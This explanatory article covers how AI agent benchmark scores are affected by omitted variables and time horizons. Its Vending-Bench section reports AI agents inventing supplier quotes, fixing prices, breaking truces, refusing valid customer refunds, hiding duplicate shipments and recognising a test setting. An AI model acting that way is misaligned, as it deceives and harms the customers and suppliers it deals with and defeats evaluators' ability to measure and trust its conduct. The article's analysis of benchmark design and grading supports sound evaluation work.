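# How omitted variables and time horizons shape what AI agent benchmark scores show

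## What an agent benchmark score is made of

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, together with software that lets it act over many steps. It might run commands, browse websites, edit files or change database records. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for agents, with a fixed procedure for scoring each attempt. Developers use the scores to judge whether a new version improves on the last one, and researchers use them to track what AI systems can do.

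Many earlier benchmarks for language models compared an answer with an answer key. An agent changes its environment, so the designers of an agent benchmark have to decide which changes count and when to check them. Much of what a score can show therefore depends on which variables they leave out, how long they let the agent work, and how long they keep observing afterward.

### From task to score

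Suppose an online shop wants to know whether an agent can run its refund desk. Its engineers write 100 customer cases, and the agent passes a case if the database ends up in the state the engineers expected.

Each case begins with a task statement, the text that tells the agent what to do. At the refund desk, it contains a customer's message, the shop's refund policy and an instruction to settle the case. The environment is whatever the agent can act on. Here it is a copy of the shop's database of orders, refunds and customer accounts, which the engineers reset before every case. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts the environment's starting state and the tool interfaces as part of the agent's input, along with the task statement.

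The harness, which some writers call a "scaffold", is the software around the model that supplies tools, prompts and memory and sets limits. The refund desk's harness gives the model tools to look up an order, issue a refund, write to the customer and end the episode, and it stops the agent after 30 steps.

Writers differ on whether the harness is part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" only for the part that decides on the next action and treats the harness as separate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, as does Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The wider definition is better suited to discussing scores because a model cannot carry out a task such as issuing a refund without some harness, so the score measures the two together.

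An episode is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Its trajectory is the record of what the agent wrote, did and observed at each step. A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, then scores the episode as a pass, a fail or a number. The refund desk uses code for final-state evaluation, which *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) defines as counting a task as solved if the episode ends in a state equivalent to a predefined target. The route to that state doesn't affect the score. Neither does the agent's description of its work, so announcing a refund doesn't count if the refund is not in the database. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, has a similar design. Its grader checks the final database and also looks for required text in the agent's messages to the customer.

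The last step is to average the results. If the agent passes 71 of the 100 cases, the shop reports 71%. A $5 refund and a $5,000 refund count equally unless someone weights them differently. Model outputs also vary from run to run, so evaluators often run each case several times and then choose how to summarize the results. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent passes a certain case three times in four and its attempts are independent, it has a 98% chance of passing at least once in three tries and a 42% chance of passing all three times.

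### Task validity and outcome validity

A reader who sees a score of 71% usually wants to infer something about the agent's ability. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) split that inference into two steps. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent did the task. Zhu and colleagues' strict definition also requires that an agent that did the task receive a pass.

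A task is valid if agents with the ability being tested can solve it and agents without that ability can't. The first condition excludes impossible tasks, and the second excludes tasks with shortcuts. Suppose that in twelve of the refund desk's cases the policy forbids a refund, so the expected final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that ends every episode immediately, without reading anything, passes all twelve. The grader checks the database correctly, but passing these cases doesn't require the ability to apply a refund policy.

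Outcome validity can fail even when the task itself is sound. For example, an agent might pay a $40 refund as two $20 entries, which the shop's accountants would accept, but a grader that checks for a single $40 entry would mark the task as failed.

A scoring artefact is a result caused by the task, environment or grader rather than by what the agent did. A false failure is a recorded fail that is a scoring artefact, like the one for the split refund. A genuine failure is an episode in which the agent did not accomplish a solvable, fairly stated task because of what it did or did not do. A false success is a recorded pass in which the agent did not accomplish the task, or accomplished it in a way the task's owner would reject. The twelve unread cases are false successes, since no shop would want a clerk to close requests without reading them.

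### Four places where a variable can be missing

An omitted variable is something relevant to what a score is meant to show but missing from the task statement, the environment, the grader or the report. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division, describing a score as the output of a pipeline of task construction, trajectory observation, scoring and reporting. This section lists the environment separately because it can match its task statement perfectly and still lack consequences that the same actions would have in the real world.

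The task statement for the refund desk doesn't mention reason codes, but every refund in the expected database has one, such as DAMAGED or LATE. An agent that sends the right amount to the right customer but leaves the field blank fails because it was never told about the codes. Omissions from the task statement typically have this result, and El Filali and Bedar argue that the evaluation then reflects guesswork instead of capability. Anthropic advises task writers to make everything the grader checks clear from the task description.

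That advice needs some judgement. If the older refunds in the database all carry codes, and the shop wants a clerk who picks up such conventions unprompted, it may be fair for the test not to mention the codes. The test then measures more than the ability to apply a refund policy, and the shop should say so when it describes the score.

The environment lacks a payment processor, the company that moves the money. In the real shop, a refund to a closed card account comes back after a few days and the customer writes again. In the simulated shop, a refund is just a row in a table, so it never comes back. An agent that checks whether the card still works therefore scores the same as one that never checks. Because actions in such an environment lack their real-world consequences, the agent gains nothing by foreseeing those consequences and never has to correct them.

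The grader compares only the orders and refunds tables, the two that a refund should change, so it doesn't check the customer accounts. Suppose an agent merges the accounts of two people with the same surname while searching for the right customer. If it then issues the correct refund, it passes, and the mistaken merge doesn't affect its score.

Wang and colleagues write a task specification as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the condition the outcome must meet, *I* the set of things that must stay true, *A* the set of authorised actions and *B* the budget. Task completion requires only that *G* hold in the final state. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action belong to *A* and that everything in *I* hold wherever it applies. For the refund desk, *I* would include the rule that other customers' accounts stay unchanged, but the grader tests only *G*, which is that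 the right refund exists.

Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing both relevant and irrelevant parts of the state. Comparing the whole database would expose the merged accounts, but it would miss a false or insulting message to the customer, because such a message doesn't change the database. Whether that matters depends on what the shop wants to claim. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) treats task success as indispensable for claims about final completion, but asks evaluators to preserve and score the relevant parts of the trajectory when the claim concerns safety, efficiency or process quality. The refund desk's grader may be good enough to support the claim that the agent recorded 71 refund decisions correctly, but it can't show that the agent handled 71 customers well.

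A report can omit the harness a model ran in. The shop might publish 71% for one model and 64% for another without mentioning that the first model's harness reminded it of the refund policy before every payment. Readers would then attribute the seven-point difference to the models. The comparison would be misleading even if every run was graded correctly. This case is the closest to what statisticians call an "omitted variable", a cause left out of an analysis so that its effect is attributed to something else.

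The four omissions also differ in how easily the engineers can repair them. They can warn readers about the unequal comparison by publishing the harness settings, but only new runs in a common harness can separate the two causes. If they kept the final databases, they can regrade the old episodes with the customer accounts included, or with the reason codes ignored. The missing payment processor is harder to repair because no refund was ever returned, so the stored episodes don't show how the agent would respond to one.

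### Three lengths of time

Writers on agents use "horizon" for several quantities. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to complete it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) narrows this to an "intrinsic horizon", the minimum number of effective actions an optimal policy would need, so that an agent's wasted actions do not make a short task count as long. Wang and colleagues separate the horizon a task requires from the one a run realises, and note that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. None of these definitions covers how long anyone observes the results. Interpreting a benchmark score requires separate names for three lengths of time.

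The work budget is the limit on how many steps, how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), how much money or how much clock time an agent can use to finish a task. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes limits on clock time, messages, turns, tokens, cost and "working time", which excludes time spent waiting for things like a busy model service. In that software, an episode that hits a limit still receives a score, nearly always "incorrect".

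The observation window is the time from an agent's action until the evaluation stops looking at its consequences. It is easily confused with the work budget because in many benchmarks both end at the same moment. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) distinguish the two in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* They define the endpoint as the moment when the evaluator stops requesting actions, and point out that a tool call may still be running then. If the claim is that an agent succeeded within 30 actions, the limit is part of the task, but if observation merely stopped after 30 actions, the limit doesn't rule out later effects from work already under way. An agent's result can be visible at the endpoint without being committed within 24 hours, or the reverse.

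Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, regardless of how long the agent takes. METR, an independent evaluation group, uses this measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing set of measurements.

A refund case has three lengths, and each can change while the others stay fixed. A skilled clerk would need ten minutes to handle a customer's report of a broken kettle, and the harness allows the agent 30 steps. The agent issues the refund just before it ends the episode, so the grader reads the database about one minute after the refund.

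| Version of the case | Work budget | Observation window | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kettle, as above | 30 steps | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Same case, higher step limit | 60 steps | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Same case, database read again a month later | 30 steps | 30 days | 10 minutes |
| Order split over three deliveries and two cards | 30 steps | 1 minute | 1 hour |

The higher step limit helps an agent that would otherwise run out of steps, but the evaluators learn nothing more about what happened to the refund. They could learn that by checking a month later, but this wouldn't give the agent any extra chance to finish. The split order requires more skill or persistence, but the evaluators still stop observing after a minute.

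A longer observation window cannot make up for a variable that the environment lacks. In the shop's copy, the database shows the same refund after 30 days as after one minute, because nothing in the copy could send the money back. Suppose the engineers add a simulated payment processor that returns failed refunds after three days, but read the database after only one minute. A more thorough grader could mark the agent down for not checking the card, if its designers had thought of that in advance, but it could not find the returned refund in any table because the return would not have happened yet. To observe the return, the engineers need both the processor and a three-day wait.

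## Choosing which outcomes the score counts

Leaving the customer accounts out of the refund desk's grading hides any damage to them. It can also make damage more likely if the agent is trying to raise its score. Confirming a customer's identity takes steps, and the harness allows only 30, so an agent that works only for the score has a reason to skip the confirmation and save those steps for the refund.

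### When leaving an outcome out makes it worse

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which an incomplete objective is bound to lead to a bad outcome. They describe each state of the world by *L* attributes. The state's utility *U* to the person the agent works for increases with every attribute, but the agent's objective depends on only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. All the attributes draw on shared resources, such as money or time, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The agent improves its objective until it reaches the highest possible value, or indefinitely if there is no highest value.

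If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its minimum. While any omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can still improve its objective by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that counts, so the state is not final.

An attribute can reach its floor without disaster if the floor is tolerable, so the main theorem requires two conditions. First, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, the agent eventually drives utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is, provided the floor is low enough for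 that *u*. This holds regardless of the choice of the *J* attributes or the optimization method.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows, compactness follows, given some technical assumptions about how utilities and costs add up.

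Suppose, for example, that an agent has 9 units of effort to divide among speed, accuracy and courtesy, and each is worth the square root of the units it receives. The best division is 3 units each, for a total value of 3 × √3 ≈ 5.20. But the agent's objective includes only speed and accuracy. The agent starts with 1 unit on each attribute and 6 units unused.

| Stage | Speed | Accuracy | Courtesy | Agent's objective | Total value |
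|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Idle units used up | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Objective at its maximum | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The objective and the total value rise together until the agent takes the last unit from courtesy, which adds 0.24 to its objective and removes 0.76 from the total. The final total of 4.24 is what 6 units would be worth if spread evenly, so a third of the resources are wasted because of the omission. The person is still better off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example, in which the designers of a content recommendation system optimize advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out diversity and community well-being. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

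With square roots, the loss is limited because courtesy can't be worth less than zero. If each attribute is worth the logarithm of its units, the even split is worth 3.30. Cutting courtesy to 0.01 units and dividing the rest equally among the other attributes lowers the total to −1.60, and cutting it to 0.0001 lowers the total to −6.20. Each hundredfold cut subtracts about 4.6, so the loss has no limit. The agent's objective still improves slightly with each cut.

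The theorem wouldn't apply if the three attributes were perfect substitutes, worth the sum of their units, because moving effort from courtesy to speed wouldn't reduce the total value. It also doesn't apply when an omitted outcome needs none of the shared resources. The theorem concerns the eventual result of unlimited optimization of a fixed objective, so it gives no date by which the harm must appear, and an agent that stops early or optimizes poorly may never cause that harm.

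A benchmark score isn't necessarily the agent's objective. If the refund agent's developers never trained it on the shop's cases, and its prompt doesn't mention how the shop grades them, leaving the accounts out of the score gives the agent no reason to neglect them. It only leaves the damage unmeasured. That changes if the developers train the agent on the score or if the prompt tells it to maximize the score. Developers can also create a weaker pressure unintentionally. If they try twenty versions of the agent and keep the highest-scoring one, they may well keep one that saves steps by skipping identity checks.

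### A year of running a vending machine

In the Vending-Bench benchmark, the prompt states the score and tells the agent to maximize it. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, which involves finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Petersson (2025) presented it as a test of whether agents can stay coherent over very long runs made up of many simple tasks. All the models had some runs that went off course because they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. Petersson also wanted to measure the ability to acquire capital, which many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios require, but did not list honest dealing as a target.

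The current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that Petersson leads. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten consecutive days. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can arrive late, and customers can write at any time to demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent in the prompt that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year.

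This closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because treating customers fairly and increasing the balance draw on the same money. Each dollar refunded lowers the score by a dollar, and the score gives no direct credit for the customer's satisfaction.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, and Andon Labs scores each one separately. A round in July 2026 drew wide coverage because of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times (2026) both gave it an average final balance of $11,182 against other agents. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,181.87 as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone, so that figure is wrong for the Arena. In the July Arena round, according to the Japanese technology site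 TechFeed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400. Opus 5, the model with the worst reported conduct, came second with about $7,000, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came third with about $3,200.

The reports of that conduct do concern the Arena. TechRepublic, citing Andon Labs' account, reported that Opus 5 invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rival agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Over six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. If the two models faced similar complaints, matching GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds would have cost Opus 5 only about $108 more per game, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance.

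The count of broken truces is hard to interpret because the truces themselves can be harmful. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes one in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, the others agreed, and it then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Such an agreement is price-fixing, which is illegal between real competitors in the United States, and customers gain when somebody breaks it. Making the agreement is arguably worse than breaking it, but an evaluator who counts only broken promises would find no fault with agents that fixed prices and kept to the agreement.

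Andon Labs published newer results in a September 2026 post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. In four Arena games among those three models, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. The table below shows the balances from solo runs and what Andon Labs reported about each model's conduct, alone or in the Arena.

| Model | Average solo balance | Reported conduct |
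|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |

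The model with the highest balance never lied, so an agent doesn't need to deceive suppliers to do well on this benchmark. Lying can still raise the score, because the score counts only the final balance and a lie can get an agent cheaper stock. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had requested and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

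### Two readings of the misconduct

On one reading, these runs show what a business should expect if it gives an agent a profit target and little supervision. Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved toward similar arrangements anyway, according to TechRepublic. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post on another Claude model, argued that models misbehave when their training environment rewards it but rationalize what they do. The simulation alone also doesn't easily explain why GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and GPT-6 Astra did not, since both ran the same kind of business for the same score.

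The other reading puts more weight on what the simulation lacks. In the July round, management answered every report with "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon" and never intervened. A real operator that invents quotes or fixes prices risks lawsuits, fines and lasting damage to its reputation. The simulated operator faces little of this risk, and it knows when its business will end. Profit is also the only standard given in the prompt, so a model could reasonably treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is allowed. Сизов reported that the agents in the July round knew their rivals were other AI models, which may have made deceiving them seem less serious.

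A model may even suspect that the people it deals with aren't real. Petersson said it was unclear whether the models recognize they are in an experiment, Vending Times reported. Evidence from November 2026 suggests that at least one did. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was being tested and recalled details from the paper on the benchmark, such as each product having a price elasticity. It took a supplier's closure for a set-up and customers' complaints for test questions. It also placed only small orders, which don't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and finished twelfth.

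The Fable 5.2 case complicates both readings. If a model thinks the customers are invented, its refusal to pay them is weak evidence about how it would treat real ones. Its balance is also weak evidence, because a model that suspects a trap may run the business differently from one that believes the business is real. An evaluator who discounts the misconduct because of the simulation must therefore discount the profit too.

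The comparison between models therefore seems the most informative part of these results, although models may also differ in how strongly they suspect a simulation. The runs are evidence that some current models lie to suppliers when lying raises the stated score and carries no visible penalty, but they don't measure how often the same models would lie when running a real shop.

Further runs could help decide between the readings. Andon Labs could add one sentence to the prompt forbidding lying and price-fixing, and keep everything else the same. If the misconduct disappeared, the models had probably read the profit instruction as permission. If it continued, the first reading would become much more plausible. The added sentence might reduce misconduct, since TechRepublic cites another benchmark, on coercion by AI managers, in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behavior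 in all the models tested. A second set of runs could keep the original prompt and add a management that investigates complaints and imposes fines.

### Weights, limits and separate columns

If Andon Labs wanted its score to reflect conduct as well as money, it could subtract an amount from the balance for each lie, broken promise or unpaid refund. The score would then be a weighted sum, and the weights can help even if they aren't exactly right. In the square-root example, if the agent's objective includes courtesy at half its true weight, the agent gives 4 units each to speed and accuracy and 1 to courtesy, for a total value of 5.00. That recovers about four fifths of the value lost by leaving courtesy out.

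Even with a weight on misconduct, an agent can still choose to misbehave if it gains more than the score deducts. If the score deducted $50 for each lie to a supplier, Opus 5.5's false quote would have made up the deduction by the 143rd soda. The right weight is also hard to set. On the July figures, with the broken truces spread over six games, Opus 5 would have stayed ahead of Kimi K3 unless the deduction for each broken truce exceeded about $2,300. Nothing in the benchmark indicates whether that is too much or too little, and when the truce is between price-fixers, it is unclear whether breaking it should lower the score or raise it.

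Refunds are easier to score because they are already in dollars. An accountant would treat a valid unpaid refund as a debt, and the benchmark could subtract the full amount from the final balance. The agent would then gain nothing by ignoring the customer. The evaluators would need to decide which complaints are valid, but that is a narrower question than how much honesty is worth.

A disqualifying condition works better for conduct that no profit should excuse. For example, a run could score zero if the agent joins a cartel, whatever its balance. Such a condition corresponds to the things that must stay true in Wang and colleagues' task specification, and some graders for customer-service agents already fail an episode over a breach of procedure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a related remedy, in which the agent must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the objective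 is suitably chosen, every gain in it is then a real gain. In the example, the agent would have to leave courtesy at 1 unit, and it would stop at the total of 5.00 instead of continuing to 4.24.

The drawback of disqualifying conditions is that a single breach counts as much as a hundred. A rule against lying to suppliers would have disqualified all three models in Andon Labs' September post and hidden a difference of more than $5,000 between the best and the worst. Grading mistakes also matter more. If a grader checks each message for lies and wrongly flags one honest message in 10,000, an agent that never lies would have a 26% to 45% chance of disqualification over a run of 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Disqualifying conditions therefore suit acts that an evaluator can define precisely and check reliably. A written offer to a competitor to fix prices probably qualifies, but excessive toughness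 in negotiation doesn't.

Andon Labs could instead leave the balance alone and publish conduct in a separate column. Readers who care about different things could then use the same results without agreeing on a weight. For example, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model earned less than its predecessor but took part in fewer price cartels. On the balance alone, it would look like a step backward. For the company's real vending machines, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) already lists capabilities and misbehavior as separate categories for monitoring. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard still ranks models by balance, and the findings about conduct are in blog posts.

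A benchmark that reports conduct needs counting rules as strict as those for money. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text available to it at that moment) or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule will miss some lies. In one email, Opus 5.5 listed what its previous distributor had supposedly charged, and every price was 78% to 80% of the real one. Accidental errors would be unlikely to produce such a constant ratio.

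Good conduct is also less likely to be a performance for the grader if the agent isn't told about the separate column and the developers don't train on it, because the agent then isn't optimizing for that measure. But the evaluators still tell the agent in the prompt that only the balance matters, so the column records the damage that this incomplete objective encourages without reducing it. The column may also have little influence on buyers and developers who look only at the ranking.

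### Revising the list after each round

All these designs require someone to think of the outcome in advance. Evaluators can also start with an incomplete list of outcomes, watch what the agents do and change the list before the next round. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by letting the person inspect the state at regular intervals and replace the objective or switch the agent off.

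Revising the objective guarantees very little by itself. In the worst case, the agent destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the objective, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Revision works better if the agent is efficient, meaning it doesn't waste what it takes from omitted attributes. The person can then name the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity, where a small increase adds the most value for the resources it uses. As long as the agent changes the world slowly enough between inspections, each round improves the total until the most sensitive attributes are no longer clearly more sensitive than the next one.

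The strongest result in the paper combines revision with the rule that omitted attributes must stay constant. In each round, the person names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent trades one off against the other. In the earlier example, the agent starts with 4 units of speed, 4 of accuracy and 1 of courtesy. Courtesy has the highest sensitivity, and speed and accuracy tie for the lowest. If the first objective includes courtesy and speed, the agent evens them out at 2.5 units each, and the total rises from 5.00 to 5.16. Doing the same with courtesy and accuracy in the next round raises it to 5.19. Further rounds approach the best possible value, 5.20, although no objective includes more than two of the three attributes.

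Benchmark designers have less information than the person in the model, who knows all *L* attributes and their current sensitivities and only has trouble putting them all into one objective. An evaluator may not know that an attribute exists until an agent has damaged it. A list based on the July reports would have included invented quotes, price cartels and ignored refunds. By September, Opus 5.5 was rejecting cartels, but the list would have missed two new problems: GPT-6 Sol was selling stock it had promised to withdraw, and Grok 4.7 had made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy in its notes. Each revision of the list also makes scores harder to compare over time, because subtracting refund debts from a balance, for example, changes what the score measures.

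A more general objection is that no list of outcomes will ever be complete. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical version in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent capable enough to find the best strategy for a fixed objective, which rewards outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. The designer's real preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the objective contains only some of the information about them. Under their conditions, making the objective safe takes an impractically large amount of information. Learning the objective from people's choices doesn't avoid the problem, because the recorded choices would have to contain at least as much information.

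This is a serious objection to the hope that a long enough list would make a score safe to maximize without limit, but a weaker one to improving a current benchmark's list. The result assumes an extremely capable agent, and Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting capability by the right amount can produce valuable outcomes from an imperfect objective. Agents on Vending-Bench 2 have scored far below the maximum. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. At this level of optimization, adding refunds or lies to the score could still improve behavior noticeably, as the half-weight did for courtesy.

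The objection favors some designs over others. Marklund and colleagues contrast objectives that reward outcomes with objectives that evaluate the agent's actions directly, such as training a system to imitate people. A rule against sending false quotes applies to an action, so evaluators can enforce it without first listing everyone a false quote might hurt. Andon Labs can regrade stored trajectories for items that nobody anticipated, as the refund desk could regrade its saved databases. Andon Labs could then count how often each model sent a newly forbidden kind of email, but it couldn't learn how the models would have behaved if they had expected to lose points for it.

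## Checking whether a recorded failure is real

An agent that passes 71 of the refund desk's 100 cases has 29 recorded failures. Some of them may be false failures, like the split refund that the shop's accountants would have accepted. It is safer for the engineers to rule out other explanations before asking what the agent did wrong. Most trajectories contain a clumsy step or two, so engineers who start with that question will usually find something, and they may then spend weeks correcting a habit that didn't affect the verdict.

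### Five questions before a diagnosis

| Question | Evidence that answers it | The verdict stays "unclear" if |
|---|---|---|
| Did the grader actually grade the episode? | The grader's own log, with the result of each check | Nobody kept the log or the final state |
| Does a reference solution pass? | A run of a known good solution through the same grader | Nobody has a solution known to be good |
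| Could the agent have known the requirement? | The task statement, and whatever the agent could look up in the environment | Reviewers can't agree on whether a convention settles the detail |
| Did the environment work? | Tool outputs, error messages and screenshots | The trajectory leaves them out |
| Would a competent person accept the result? | The final state or answer, compared with the task statement | The record doesn't show what the agent produced |

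A failure is genuine if the answers to the first four questions are yes and the answer to the last is no. It makes sense to diagnose the agent only if the failure is genuine. Asking the questions in this order saves work, since nobody needs to judge a result that the grader never examined, and one run of a reference solution checks a task for every agent. Unclear episodes can stay recorded as failures, but the report should state how many there are so that readers know how much the score might change.

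In software benchmarks, an ungraded episode can easily look like a failure. In the SWE-bench family, an agent receives a code repository and a description of a problem, and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 episodes on one of these benchmarks in which the grader couldn't install its tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also change. On at least one of the tasks, every correct patch has to edit that file. Ungraded episodes also occur on HAL, Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. If the evaluators saved the agent's work, they can easily fix the problem by running a repaired grader on it.

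Dan and colleagues also ran two patches through the grader for every task they kept. The reference patch, taken from the project's own fix, passed every time, and an empty patch failed every time. If a reference patch fails, every agent's failure on that task is suspect. A pass is weaker evidence that the agents' failures are real, because developers usually write tests to confirm one particular fix, and those tests may reject another that works equally well.

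*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which doesn't appear in the task statement. An agent could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but it would fail the test.

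To find such tasks, Aggarwal and Hu ask whether every correct fix would pass if it were written by competent developers who know the repository and have read the task statement, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. They put this question to two models separately, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flag a task if both predict that some reasonable fix would fail. On 206 tasks with known answers, this procedure flagged 89% of those that human auditors had found too strict and 4% of those that were fine. These were clear cases, so the error rates on borderline tasks are probably higher.

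The two models didn't see the repository, which might contain a convention that settles the missing detail, just as the codes on older refunds might settle it at the refund desk. A more direct check is to have a person attempt the task. Whenever the engineers working with Dan and colleagues rewrote a task statement to fix a reported defect, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

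Faults in the environment usually show up in the trajectory. One task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information, so no agent could have completed it. But an obstacle that stopped one agent isn't necessarily a fault. If other agents got past the same pop-up window, the failure is real. Running out of steps isn't a fault in the environment either, because the step limit is part of the test.

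To check whether a recorded failure is real, someone has to look at what the agent produced. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, is about the single-book recommendations among the top ten posts on a books forum. An agent correctly listed all five, but the grader marked it as a failure.

### The audit of 150 computer-use failures

The WebArena answer and the battery task both come from a July 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues of computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs much as a person would. They sampled public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and ran no new episodes. They drew the sample with a fixed random seed, alternating among agents or types of application so that none dominated. They used eight of the 158 trajectories to refine their labeling rules and audited the other 150.

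Two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, each labeled all 150 trajectories from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 trajectories on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus a random 30 on which they agreed. Dong and colleagues accepted the models' shared label for the remaining 46.

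They concluded that 23 of the 150 fail verdicts (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7% of the 150), the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. Another five verdicts remained unclear.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
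| WebArena (self-hosted websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

The causes differ between benchmarks. WebArena's grader compares text and rejected acceptable answers, while OSWorld's grader failed to recognize valid solutions that its designers hadn't foreseen. AssistantBench sends agents onto the live web, where they ran into search engines that didn't work and CAPTCHAs that blocked them. WorkArena checks specific fields in business records, and the audit found no wrong verdicts there.

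These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. By the method used for the overall interval, WorkArena's 0 of 24 is consistent with a true error rate of up to 14%, and WebArena's 5 of 23 with a rate between 10% and 42%.

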